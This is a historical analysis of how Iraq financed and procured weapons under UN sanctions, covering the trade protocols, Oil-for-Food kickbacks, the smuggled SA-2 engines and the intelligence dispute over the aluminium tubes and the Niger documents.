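After destroying its hidden weapons in 1991, Iraq would have needed foreign equipment and materials to build new ones, and for several years it could afford very little. National output per head fell from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995. The MIC, which did much of the buying for weapons projects, had a budget of only $7.8 million in 1996. By 2003 it had grown to $500 million, according to the Iraq Survey Group. Over the same years, Iraq learned to earn large amounts of hard currency outside UN control.

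### Where the money came from

Most of the illicit money came from trade agreements with nearby governments, known as protocols. Jordan bought Iraqi oil under one throughout the sanctions, and this trade kept the regime solvent until Oil-for-Food began. Because Jordan depended on Iraqi oil, the 661 Committee "took note" of its imports in May 1991, neither approving nor condemning them. Syria and Turkey agreed to protocols in 2000, and Egypt traded under one for less than a year, starting in August 2001.

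Under the Syrian protocol, Iraq sold crude oil to Syria for about $6 less than the price the UN authorised. Syria used this cheap oil at home and exported its own at the market price. It put 60 per cent of what it owed Iraq into an account at the Commercial Bank of Syria. Iraq could spend this money on Syrian goods or on foreign goods bought through Syria. Syria paid the other 40 per cent in cash. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Syria was also more willing than any other neighbour to let military goods cross its territory.

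Iraq also made money from Oil-for-Food. The UN's oil overseers allowed traders a fairly large profit on each barrel, and in September 2000 Iraq began to demand a share of it. The surcharge started at 10 cents a barrel and later usually rose to 25 to 30 cents. Traders paid into accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or took cash to Iraqi embassies, most often the one in Moscow. Some companies refused to pay. From October 2001 the United States and Britain acted to remove the excess profit by changing the price of the oil, which was easier than policing the traders. This ended the surcharges, and Iraq sent its last invoice for them in September 2002.

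Kickbacks on imports brought in far more than the surcharges. If a supplier bid $1 million, Iraqi officials told it to write $1.1 million in the contract. In Jordan, the supplier often deposited the extra $100,000 in advance as a performance bond, which a bank normally returns once the goods arrive. When the UN paid the full price, the bank sent the bond to an Iraqi account instead. The UN thus paid the kickbacks from the account it had set up to keep oil money away from Saddam. Reviewers in New York checking a water pump for military uses would have seen only a slightly high price.

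Private buyers also took oil outside both systems. The crews of small tankers bribed Iranian naval units for passage through Iran's waters, then quickly crossed the narrow part of the Gulf to the United Arab Emirates to avoid the international patrols that enforced the embargo.

Iraq also used its legal oil exports to buy political support. The UN let Iraq choose its customers, and Saddam personally approved a secret list of people, companies and political parties to receive oil allocations. Recipients outside the oil business could resell their allocations at a profit of 10 to 35 cents a barrel. By volume, about 30 per cent of the oil went to Russian recipients, 15 per cent to French and 10 per cent to Chinese. All three countries had vetoes in the Security Council. The Iraq Survey Group had no direct evidence that the individuals and political organisations on the list received the proceeds,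 so the list is better evidence of whom Iraq wanted to influence than of whether it succeeded.

### Checking the total

In its key findings, the Iraq Survey Group estimated Iraq's income outside UN-approved channels at more than $11 billion from the early 1990s to the war, but the amounts listed beneath that figure add up to about $10.7 billion. The body of the chapter gives a lower total and different components.

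| Source of income | Key findings | Body of the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Trade protocols | over $7.5 billion | about $8 billion |
| Kickbacks on imports | $2 billion, including surcharges | $1.512 billion |
| Surcharges on oil | $230 million in "other" surcharges | $228.6 million |
| Sales to private buyers | $990 million | $1.2 billion |
| Sum of the parts | about $10.7 billion | about $10.9 billion |
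| Total as printed | more than $11 billion | $10.9 billion |

The second version is better because its parts add up. The key findings seem to count the oil surcharges twice, once with the kickbacks and once separately. Their figure for private sales matches the records for 1998 to 2003 but leaves out an estimated $210 million from earlier years. They also give a lower figure for the protocols. The separate estimates for Jordan ($4.4 billion), Syria ($2.8 billion), Turkey ($710 million) and Egypt ($33 million) total more than $7.9 billion.

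Some of these figures are much firmer than others. An annex printed after *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)* explains the methods. For Syria, Turkey, Egypt and the surcharges, investigators had records of what Iraq's state oil marketing company collected. Iraq provided little data on Jordan, so for 1991 to 1995 they assumed $400 million a year, half from the growth of Iraq's debt to Jordan and half from an estimate of other trade. They estimated the kickbacks at 10 per cent of the value of the contracts that Baghdad had probably signed after the scheme began. That estimate is too high if the usual rate was lower, but it may be too low if, as the group suspected, Iraq had taken similar payments since the start of Oil-for-Food.

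The amounts from each source of Iraq's illicit income are uncertain. *Observations on the Oil for Food Program and Areas for Further Investigation* (Christoff, 2004) gave an estimate of $10.1 billion for 1997 to 2002 alone, made by the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for the US Congress. That total is close to the Iraq Survey Group's estimate for the whole period of sanctions. However, it includes $4.4 billion from surcharges and illicit charges on imports, two and a half times the ISG's figure for kickbacks and surcharges together.

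The tables include trade under the Jordanian protocol, although according to the annex this trade was not considered illicit because the UN knew about it. Without Jordan, the total falls to about $6.5 billion. The larger figure is still the relevant one for judging what Iraq could afford, since Iraq could spend its credit in Jordan on goods that Jordan had imported from elsewhere.

The timing of the illicit income matters more than the exact total. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) estimated that it rose from $250 million in 1996 to $2.76 billion in 2001. The Syrian and Turkish protocols, the surcharges and the main kickback scheme all began in 2000. Together with the Egyptian protocol and continued sales to Jordan, they brought in about $6.7 billion from 2000 until the war, more than 60 per cent of Iraq's illicit income since 1991. Inspectors were absent from Iraq for most of that period. Saddam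 predicted in a January 2000 speech that the embargo "will corrode by itself", and he had reason to believe this for the next two years.

Iraq did not spend all of its illicit income on weapons. Saddam paid his loyalists well and employed 7,000 construction workers to build palaces and mosques. An estimated $2 billion was still unspent in foreign accounts when the regime fell, including $842 million in Syria. This was partly because Iraq could spend the credit portion only through the country that had bought the oil.

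### How a purchase worked

A purchase typically began when an MIC factory needed a part or a machine and issued a tender. For ordinary goods, any contractor approved by the MIC's security staff could bid. For specialised equipment, the MIC invited bids only from particular suppliers, through their agents in Iraq or Jordan. An informal committee of seven then chose the winner based on price and the MIC's rating of the supplier.

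*Regime Finance and Procurement*, the Duelfer report's chapter on smuggling and how Iraq paid for it, describes a secret budget that operated alongside the ordinary state budget, under Saddam and his Economic Affairs Committee. This second budget used illicit hard currency to pay for banned goods and worked best after 1995.

Next, the factory passed the contract to a trading company that the MIC controlled. The most important of these companies was Al-Basha'ir, which the MIC set up in 1991. Munir al-Qubaysi, who had worked for the Iraqi Intelligence Service for 15 years, ran it from the late 1990s. Al-Basha'ir also traded in food, building materials and generators, so its weapons orders were mixed in with hundreds of ordinary ones. Its staff prepared two sets of papers for a sensitive purchase. One described the real goods, and officials gave it to a security service or kept it at home. The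 other described something harmless, such as air-conditioning systems when the real goods were spare parts for tanks, and the bank transfers matched these false papers.

Iraqi intelligence officers looked for sellers abroad, often posing as commercial attachés at Iraqi embassies. Foreign middlemen bought the goods or took delivery of them for a commission. The main one in Syria was SES International, whose owner ran security for his cousin, President Bashar al-Assad. SES moved missile technology from Belarus under the protection of Syrian intelligence and took 10 per cent of the contract price.

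The seller still had to get the goods out of its own country. Governments that license arms exports usually want an end-user certificate, a document stating who will finally receive the goods. In 1999 Syria agreed with Iraqi envoys to alter shipping papers so that military equipment looked civilian, and to name its own defence ministry as the end user. An export official who checked the paperwork would then see a sale to Syria, which was under no UN embargo.

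Iraq was still trying to buy weapons through third countries with false certificates just before the invasion. In January and February 2003, an Iraqi delegation negotiated with Rosoboronexport, Russia's state arms exporter, for anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles. According to Iraqi documents, the company's executives insisted on this method because a government agency could not be seen to supply Iraq. On their way home, the Iraqis stopped in Damascus to get certificates from the Syrian defence ministry. Russia denied supplying weapons to Iraq, and the Iraq Survey Group did not know how much of the equipment arrived before the war.

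Ships usually unloaded at the Syrian ports of Latakia or Tartus, and trucks took the goods on to Iraq. Goods also came by air. According to a former Iraqi diplomat, embassy staff smuggled radar jammers, night-vision equipment and small missile components on weekly charter flights from Moscow through Damascus, from 2001 until the war. The UN had notice of the flights, but some were not inspected.

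None of these purchases went through the 661 Committee, and the 1996 notification system could not catch them if the supplier's government believed the goods were going to Syria. That left enforcement by national governments, which was uneven. India investigated an engineering company, NEC, in 2001, but the company kept selling to Iraq and looked for better ways to hide the sales. Governments stopped some shipments, though, including a shipment of the aluminium tubes that became central to the American case about Iraq's nuclear programme.

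The network was less efficient than the Iraq Survey Group's general description might suggest. In January 2003 Al-Basha'ir complained to the head of the MIC that Russian firms had still not completed deliveries under four contracts from December 2001. Buyers cannot easily sue suppliers who sell illegally, and an Iraqi factory that received the wrong part had little choice but to order another. The signed contracts on which the group relied heavily therefore overstate what Iraq obtained.

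### Rocket engines from Polish scrapyards

The best-documented purchase was of engines from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile also known as the Volga. The Polish army had retired its SA-2s, and a military property agency had sent them to scrapyards. Iraq wanted the engines for its own ballistic missile, the Al Samud II.

The buyer in Poland was a front company called Ewex. One of its founders, Amir al-Tikriti, was an Iraqi doctoral student with links to Iraqi intelligence. Ewex used scrap dealers and other middlemen to collect engines from the yards, then sold them to Al-Karamah, the Iraqi state company that built the missile. ARMOS, a joint Iraqi–Russian trading company under the MIC, handled contracts for a commission, $3,750 in one case. Iraq signed four contracts between January 2001 and August 2002.

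Captured letters show that one batch of 96 engines cost $1,263,360, or $13,160 each. The director of Al-Karamah asked the MIC to transfer a quarter of this, $315,840, to a bank account in Jordan. Some engines arrived damaged, and officials argued over whether to deduct penalties. They decided to pay in full and settle the compensation in later contracts.

In April 2002 Amir al-Tikriti asked for more time to deliver because the shipments had to take roundabout routes to avoid UN inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies. Three shipments moved that year. The third brought 32 engines and 750 related items to Tartus, and Al-Karamah took them to Baghdad. The MIC also arranged a second route through Jordan in case someone intercepted the cargoes bound for Syria. Ewex was still helping to obtain engines in early 2003. Polish police arrested company officials that year and recovered contracts,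 shipping documents and letters to Iraqi customers.

The Iraq Survey Group estimated that about 280 engines came from Poland, though one senior Iraqi official remembered about 200. Contracts indicated a total of at least 380, and the others may have come from Russia or Belarus. If each engine cost as much as those in the batch of 96, Iraq paid about $5 million in total, less than a fifth of one per cent of its illicit income in 2001. Iraq's budget was no longer a real constraint on buying parts like these. The embargo led instead to delays, damaged goods and commissions, and Iraq had to build missiles around whatever parts a scrapyard had.

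### Missiles and the 150-kilometre limit

Missiles differed from Iraq's other weapons programmes because the UN had banned only those with a range of more than 150 kilometres. This let Iraq keep its missile engineers and most of its missile factories working on projects that nominally complied with the ceasefire. The engineers could apply most of what they learned from building legal missiles to illegal ones. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the exception had put Iraq in a position for a possible "breakout", a quick move from permitted work to prohibited weapons.

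Missile work sped up after Iraq gained Oil-for-Food revenue in 1996 and ended cooperation with the inspectors in 1998. The regime authorised its engineers to design missiles that would exceed the 150-kilometre limit. By 2002 the army had received two new types, the liquid-fuelled Al Samud II, which exceeded the limit, and the solid-fuelled Al Fat'h. Iraq had started the Al Samud II only in 2001. Russian engineers and technicians reviewed the designs and helped with its rapid development, and firms in Belarus, Russia and Yugoslavia supplied guidance and control equipment.

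The group also found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, and for a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres. A missile with a range near 1,000 kilometres could have reached Israel from western Iraq. None of these designs went into production, and only one reportedly got beyond the design phase.

The engines are one of the main reasons to think Iraq took the longer-range designs seriously. Iraq said all 380 were for the Al Samud II, but the Iraq Survey Group thought this was more than the programme needed at the time, and pointed out that a cluster of SA-2 engines could power a larger missile. Iraq had also built a new test stand that could hold engine clusters with some modification, and had equipped its solid-fuel plants with a large mixer and a casting pit suitable for bigger motors.

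Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. A buyer who expects many second-hand engines to arrive damaged has good reason to order extra, and engineers often build a test stand larger than they currently need. The group found no evidence that Iraq had fitted the Polish engines to missiles in service, so there was no record of how it meant to divide them up. But the designs make the innocent explanations less convincing, and the evidence as a whole supports the group's judgement that Saddam wanted long-range missiles again. It does not show that Iraq was close to having them, and the group said only that the missiles were "potentially" meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

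Iraq tried to buy complete missiles, which could have saved it years of development. In August 1999 the director of Iraqi intelligence corresponded with a North Korean arms company about technology for missiles with a range of 1,300 kilometres. A North Korean delegation came to Baghdad in October 2000. According to an Iraqi defence ministry memo, the commander of Iraq's missile force brought up Scuds and the No Dong, a North Korean missile with a stated range of 1,500 kilometres. One of the main Iraqi negotiators later denied to investigators that anyone had discussed longer-range missiles.

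By mid-2001 Iraq had signed contracts worth $10 million with North Korean companies, mainly for parts and upgrades for shorter-range systems. Four more contracts, for guidance components, batteries and test equipment, followed a visit to North Korea that September. The North Koreans then backed away, saying they would study the matter. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that they had delivered Scuds or any other longer-range missile.

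Iraq's suppliers provided engines, gyroscopes, machine tools and advice, but apparently no finished long-range missiles. Size and risk must be part of the reason. A scrap dealer can sell a crate of old engines without his government's knowledge, but only a government or its state arms company can sell a No Dong missile, and the United States would probably have noticed its arrival. The controls on Iraq were least effective for goods that were small, cheap and available from many sellers. Iraq still had to turn the parts into weapons in factories and on test ranges that inspectors could visit.

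### How the Al Samud II came to light

Resolution 1441, under which the inspectors returned in November 2002, also required Iraq to make a full declaration of its weapons programmes. Iraq submitted the declaration in December. Foreign governments and inspectors found little new in it and judged it incomplete. On missiles, however, it gave details of the Al Samud II, the Al Fat'h, new production facilities and new designs for small drones.

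UNMOVIC now had Iraq's description of the missiles and inspectors who could look at them. In February 2003 the UN called together a panel of outside experts to examine the two types. Because of the panel's work, the UN banned the Al Samud II and ordered Iraq to destroy it. Iraq started destroying the missiles in early March but had not finished when the inspectors left later that month.

The UN had not prevented Iraq from importing the engines, hiring the foreign engineers or delivering the missile to the army. But about three months after its inspectors returned, it had identified the violation and ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Iraq began destroying them even though an invasion looked likely and it had strong military reasons to keep them. The invasion force on its border put Iraq under more pressure to comply than it would have faced in 2001, so the episode does not show what inspections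 could have achieved alone.

The exposure also depended on Iraq's own declaration. One likely reason Iraq declared the Al Samud II is that it presented the missile as a permitted one with a range close to the limit, so declaring it seemed less dangerous than being caught hiding it. Iraq could not say the same of its designs for missiles with ranges of 400 kilometres and more. Drawings were also much harder for inspectors to find than missiles in service, and the Iraq Survey Group included these designs among its own discoveries after the invasion.

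The pre-war intelligence was also most accurate on missiles. The National Intelligence Estimate was right that Iraq was deploying missiles that exceeded the range limit, though wrong that it was hiding Scuds.

### The drones

Most of the American agencies had also believed that Iraq was developing a drone to spread biological agent. Iraq had declared work on unmanned aircraft between 1991 and 1998, and by 2002 it was developing a series of new small drones, which it described in the December declaration. Drones were subject to the same 150-kilometre range limit as missiles.

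The procurement network helped here as well. A source told the Iraq Survey Group that in 2001 and 2002 a Ukrainian company, Orliss, had supplied engines and gyroscopes for drones, and that its director had left business cards at Ibn Firnas, an Iraqi company. The group wrote only that Orliss "may have" supplied military goods.

These purchases show that Iraq wanted better drones, but a drone that carries a camera needs an engine and a gyroscope as much as one that sprays a biological agent. To support the American claim, investigators would have needed to find a sprayer, trials with a simulated agent, or a link to people working on biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found no direct evidence that Iraq had planned a new biological weapons programme or done biological weapons work for military purposes after 1996, so there was no known agent for the drones to carry. On this point the Air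 Force's dissent in the NIE was more accurate than the majority view.

### The list of suspected dual-use purchases

Missile engines are plainly military, so any sale of them to Iraq broke the embargo. Sales of dual-use goods are harder to judge, because the UN had approved many of them. The Iraq Survey Group's *Suspected WMD-Related Dual-Use Goods and Procurement Transactions* lists purchases, attempted purchases and requests for bids that might have helped Iraq develop or make banned weapons. Most of the entries appear under headings such as "Possible Breaches of UN Sanctions by Austrian Companies".

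The introduction to the list is much more guarded than the headings. The group said it often lacked the full technical specifications of the goods and did not know whether the UN had approved the sale. Without this information, it "cannot determine whether UN sanctions were actually breached". It also said investigating possible breaches was outside its task.

The entries vary widely in what they show. In August 2001 a French firm asked companies in South Korea and Germany to bid for 20 mobile laboratory trucks, supposedly for Iraq's water and sewage company. A Jordanian trading company tried to buy a DNA synthesiser from a German company. In January 2003 an Indian company offered 10 tonnes of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic for anthrax and many common infections, but the group could not confirm that the deal went through. The group listed an Italian company because an Iraqi firm had asked it,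 through a Jordanian intermediary, for the price of autoclaves, which laboratories use to sterilise equipment with steam. It noted in the entry that a biological weapons programme could do without them.

Two magnet purchases show why the stage of a deal matters. A MIC company signed a contract with a Romanian firm in about 2000 for a production line that would make a tonne of magnets a year, but it never received any equipment. The same company ordered magnetic materials from a firm in Belarus and received a press and a mixer. Both deals are listed as possible breaches, so a count of entries would give them equal weight, although only the second added to what Iraq could do.

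The entry on Denmark turned out to be wrong. The Iraq Survey Group wrote in the 2004 edition, under the heading "2001—Procurement of Precise Atomizer Nozzles", that Iraq was believed to have obtained two spray dryers from a Danish company, Niro Atomizer. A spray dryer can turn a liquid containing anthrax spores into a fine powder, which lasts much longer. In a note of March 2005, Duelfer announced that the group had removed the entry because Iraq had acquired the equipment before the UN imposed sanctions. Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* reports that the CIA released the final material on 25 April.

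A careful editor could have caught the mistake in 2004, because the entry says one of the dryers had stood in the Al Hakam plant, which the UN demolished in 1996. Iraq therefore could not have bought that machine in 2001. The group apparently had good information that the dryer existed but poor information about when it was sold, which determined whether the sale was legal. Other entries could have the same weakness, since many rest on a single report of a contact between companies.

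The Iraq Survey Group had acknowledged this risk in its chapter on procurement. It named foreign companies and individuals for the sake of openness, but warned that Iraqi documents often did not confirm that a deal had gone ahead and that some suppliers might not have known they were breaking the sanctions. The correction for Niro Atomizer came about six months after the accusation. The other companies remained on a public list of suspected suppliers to a weapons programme, and the investigators who compiled it had no mandate to find out whether the suspicion was justified.

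## The aluminium tubes and the nuclear programme

A shipment of aluminium tubes that never reached Iraq alarmed Washington more than any other Iraqi purchase, including the hundreds of smuggled rocket engines that did arrive. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, most American intelligence agencies called Iraq's pursuit of such tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They thought Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, while Iraq said they were for rockets.

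Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs in concentrated form. A gas centrifuge helps to concentrate it by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a slim cylinder, the rotor, tens of thousands of times a minute. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, collect near the wall, and a pipe draws off the gas that is richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so a plant for a weapons programme links thousands of them.

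A rotor of ordinary metal would burst at such speeds, so engineers need a material that is very strong for its weight, such as carbon fibre, certain special steels or high-strength aluminium. The UN therefore put high-strength aluminium tubes on its list of controlled nuclear dual-use goods for Iraq. The same alloys are useful in aircraft and light rockets.

### What the IAEA had dismantled

The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, a chapter of the Duelfer report, describes a programme that employed several thousand people by early 1991. Its main enrichment method sent a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter atoms curved more tightly and landed in a separate collector. The plant at Tarmiya that used this method had begun to produce micrograms of enriched uranium. Iraq was also developing centrifuges, using European designs that German engineers had brought to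 Baghdad starting in 1988. By mid-1990 it had tested one centrifuge with uranium gas, using an imported carbon-fibre rotor about 145 millimetres wide. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to turn its research-reactor fuel into material for a single bomb, but failed.

American intelligence had missed much of this. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one. According to the WMD Commission, this discovery influenced their judgements for years.

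The IAEA dismantled the programme. After its inspectors caught Iraq hiding the magnetic equipment in the summer of 1991, Iraq dug up large quantities of it and handed it over for destruction. In September the inspectors seized documents about the weapons work, and Iraq admitted that it had planned to develop and assemble the bomb at the Al Athir complex. The IAEA destroyed the complex between April and June 1992. It also had the highly enriched reactor fuel shipped out of the country, sealed a uranium mine, and destroyed or stored the centrifuge parts it found. Bombing had already wrecked Iraq's main plant for extracting uranium from ore.

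Husayn Kamil's defection in 1995 brought to light more documents, along with spools of carbon fibre. In October 1997 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had a technically coherent picture of the old programme. The agency still lacked centrifuge documents and had gaps in its knowledge of Iraq's weapon designs and the foreign help Iraq had received.

### An estimate without a starting date

In October 1997, the American agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence restated its view that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material for a weapon, with some foreign help. The committee had no firm evidence that Iraq had started. But six years had passed since the Gulf War, and the committee could not be certain whether the starting point "was in the past or future", the WMD Commission reported.

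This was an estimate of how much work remained, so any date for a bomb depended on when, or whether, Iraq restarted. Iraq could have had the material by 1996 to 1998 if it had restarted in 1991, or between 2003 and 2005 if it had waited until the inspectors left at the end of 1998. Analysts therefore needed a sign that work had begun. At the end of 2000 they still had no firm sign, though they assumed that Iraq wanted to restart and, without inspectors, had the opportunity.

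The tubes seemed to be a sign that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies put the earliest likely date for an Iraqi nuclear weapon at 2007 to 2009, five to seven years away.

### The seizure

In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was looking for tubes made of 7075-T6 aluminium alloy. That June, authorities in the Middle East seized a shipment bound for Iraq, and American agencies obtained samples. A book passage reproduced in National Review gives the quantity as 60,000 tubes. Albright (2003), a physicist who studies nuclear proliferation, wrote that Iraq had tried to acquire more than 100,000, which may include later orders.

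According to the passage in National Review, the Iraqi agent tried to get the tubes released by claiming that they were for racing-car parts in Lebanon. Sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, so telling the truth would have lost him the shipment even if the tubes were for rockets. His lie therefore suggested that the purchase was illegal, which was true, but did not show what Iraq meant to make.

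The seizure also ended any chance of following the tubes to the factory that had ordered them, although this would have been difficult anyway without inspectors in Iraq. The agencies were left to argue about the possible uses of a tube of that size and alloy. They all agreed that Iraq could have used the tubes in centrifuges, and the WMD Commission found that this agreement led many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to treat them as evidence of a restarted programme. But governments put goods on a control list because of what a buyer could do with them, so an item's place on the list does not show why a particular buyer wants it.

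### Rocket casings or rotors

The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. It became more confident when the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialises in conventional weapons, judged them a poor choice for rockets. But the Energy Department, which employs the government's main nuclear experts, thought Iraq could adapt the tubes for centrifuges but had more likely ordered them for the Nasser 81, a rocket 81 millimetres wide.

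| | Tubes Iraq sought | Iraq's 81 mm rocket | Centrifuge rotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | Carbon fibre in Iraq's most advanced machine before 1991; high-strength aluminium in older designs |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | About 145 mm in Iraq's carbon-fibre machine |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1.0 to 2.8 mm in one old design, as the CIA read it; over 3.0 mm in another |
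| Permitted range of outer diameter | 0.1 mm | 0.4 mm (1997 drawing) | Narrower than for the tubes, according to the Energy Department |

The tubes matched the rocket in everything except the tolerances, the small variations in size that the buyer would accept. Iraq had declared the rocket and its alloy to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had circulated the rocket's dimensions in August 2001, but the Army centre's two main rocket analysts did not know them. The centre also thought the alloy was unlikely to be used for a rocket casing, although Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had made rockets from it.

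A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the idea because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The analysts also gave too much weight to the price, citing the "high" cost of up to $17.50 a tube in the NIE as a sign that the purchase was important. But an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances.

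Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined the tubes for the CIA and found that, as centrifuge rotors, they could enrich uranium, but poorly. Iraq's carbon-fibre centrifuge had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges with the tubes as rotors to make material for one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges. The Energy Department thought it highly unlikely that a country seeking a bomb would choose a method that needed so many machines. But an army that fires rockets in salvoes can easily use tens of thousands of casings.

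The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was far from ideal. The tubes resembled the rotors in two old centrifuge designs, and aluminium centrifuges were the only kind Iraq had built without extensive foreign help. This was a reasonable argument about a country under embargo, but the inventor of one of the designs had never got it beyond a pilot plant. Iraq would also have had to rework the tubes substantially, which made no sense if it had just insisted on such exact dimensions.

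Contractors for the CIA tested whether the tubes could withstand the speeds a centrifuge requires. Before the NIE, they reported spinning one successfully at 60,000 revolutions a minute. In January 2003, further tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractors had not separated failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. The contractors issued a correction, and the agency concluded from it that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions a minute. The Energy Department did not accept this. At most, the tests could have shown that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, which the department had never denied.

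### The true explanation as a cover story

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, which matched the measurements, but the Army centre called this "a poorly disguised cover story". The CIA told senior officials that Iraq had made up the story to hide the tubes' nuclear use and might be exploiting press reports of the dispute among the agencies.

Analysts had good reason to distrust Iraqi denials, because Iraq had lied about its enrichment work in 1991. But Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether they were for rockets or centrifuges, so the statement alone should have changed an analyst's opinion very little. Some analysts instead counted it as further evidence for centrifuges. The WMD Commission wrote that the centrifuge theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved".

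Analysts could have used the dates to test whether the rockets were a cover story. Five years before the seizure, Iraq had declared that it used the alloy in the rocket, so it could not have invented that use in response. Ja'far Diya' Ja'far, who had led the nuclear weapons programme before 1991, later pointed out that rockets would also have been a poor cover because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

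### How the agencies divided in the NIE

The agencies that supported the NIE's nuclear judgement did so with "moderate confidence", but they disagreed about the evidence for it. The Energy Department dissented about the tubes but accepted the judgement, citing Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep nuclear staff together, activity at suspect sites and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both the judgement and the claim about the tubes, and saw at most a limited effort.

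The Energy Department dismissed the evidence that the other agencies considered strongest and relied on evidence they considered secondary, some of which was wrong. For example, the NIE stated that many workers at a planned magnet plant had come from the old centrifuge programme, but they had worked on magnetic separation. The department's representative at the drafting told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting", but denied that there had been any political pressure.

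### The Niger documents

Iraq bought uranium concentrate (yellowcake) from Niger in 1981 and did not report one of the two shipments, so a new purchase was plausible. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports of such a purchase. The service said one report contained the text of an agreement, signed in July 2000, for 500 tons.

Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract, but he remembered meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He took this to mean yellowcake and had let the matter drop because of the sanctions.

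In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed agreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau warned that month that the documents might be fake, but the CIA did not evaluate them for months. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President Bush cited a British finding that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa.

The United States gave the documents to the IAEA in February and expressed concern about their authenticity. The IAEA quickly recognised them as forgeries. They gave officials the wrong titles, cited an out-of-date law and referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA did not dispute the IAEA's conclusion in its memorandum of 11 March, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), and it withdrew the three original reports in April.

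Exposing the forgery left open whether Iraq had looked for uranium elsewhere. The Iraq Survey Group searched for other attempts and found only one offer, which Iraq appears to have refused. In May 2001 the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi reported that a Ugandan businessman had offered to sell it uranium, supposedly from the Congo. The embassy said it had told him that Iraq did not deal in such materials, explained the sanctions and added that Baghdad was not concerned with such matters at the moment. Ja'far said that Iraq had had two contacts with Niger after 1998, neither about uranium. An unsigned oil contract that the group recovered supports his account of one contact.

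Yellowcake alone would have done little to help Iraq build a bomb. Iraq had bought nearly 500 tons of it in the early 1980s but had no working plant to convert it into a form suitable for enrichment.

### What inspectors concluded before the war

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, reported the results of its inspections to the Security Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion. Inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 they had never inspected before. They had taken air, water and soil samples and surveyed some 2,000 kilometres for radiation in three weeks. At most sites, they found that Iraq's industry had deteriorated substantially over the previous four years as skilled people left and equipment went without maintenance.

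The agency brought in specialists in making centrifuges to investigate the tubes. Iraq supplied design documents, purchase records, samples and committee minutes. The team learned that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and that successive committees had changed them. It concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. It also found that none of the magnets Iraq had declared would work directly in a centrifuge bearing.

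ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme". He added that Iraq had broken the sanctions by trying to buy tubes and magnets, and that any verification leaves some uncertainty. His inspectors had reached this conclusion in just over three months. Unlike the analysts in Washington, they could visit the factories and ask the engineers why the specifications had changed.

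The CIA still believed that the tubes were for centrifuges. A sceptic could also object that the IAEA had relied partly on papers that Iraq chose to give it when it was desperate to avoid a war. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could compare Iraq's account with captured documents and the testimony of officials in custody.

### Why Iraq wanted such exact tubes

David Kay had spoken publicly about the tubes in September 2002. When he presented the Iraq Survey Group's interim findings in October 2003, he said little about the tubes, and Albright noted a sharp contrast with his earlier statements. The group finally concluded that Iraq's efforts to make 81-millimetre rockets best explained its interest in the tubes. It found no programme to design a centrifuge with an 81-millimetre aluminium rotor.

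The rocket was a poor weapon. Iraq had copied an Italian air-to-ground rocket but fired it from ground launchers. It reportedly scattered about twice as widely as Iraq's 122-millimetre rockets. Many engineers wanted to abandon it, but the army already had launchers, and Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who had run the MIC since 1997, wanted rockets for them.

In 2000 Huwaysh set up a committee to make the rocket more accurate. Its 17 members decided that the rockets varied too much in weight. They reduced the permitted variation in the body's weight from 150 grams either way, on the 1997 drawing, to 30 grams, and tightened the tolerances on its diameters accordingly. A source from the rocket programme said that some of these changes made no technical sense and that the members wanted to look effective.

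Fear of punishment made the requirements even stricter. Engineers expected to have to pay for rejected tubes, and perhaps to go to prison until they could, so the lead production engineer demanded walls twice as uniform in thickness as the rocket reportedly needed. The requirements for special packaging and a protective coating came from a 1998 factory visit, when Huwaysh was reportedly angry to find that tubes from Germany had corroded in outdoor storage.

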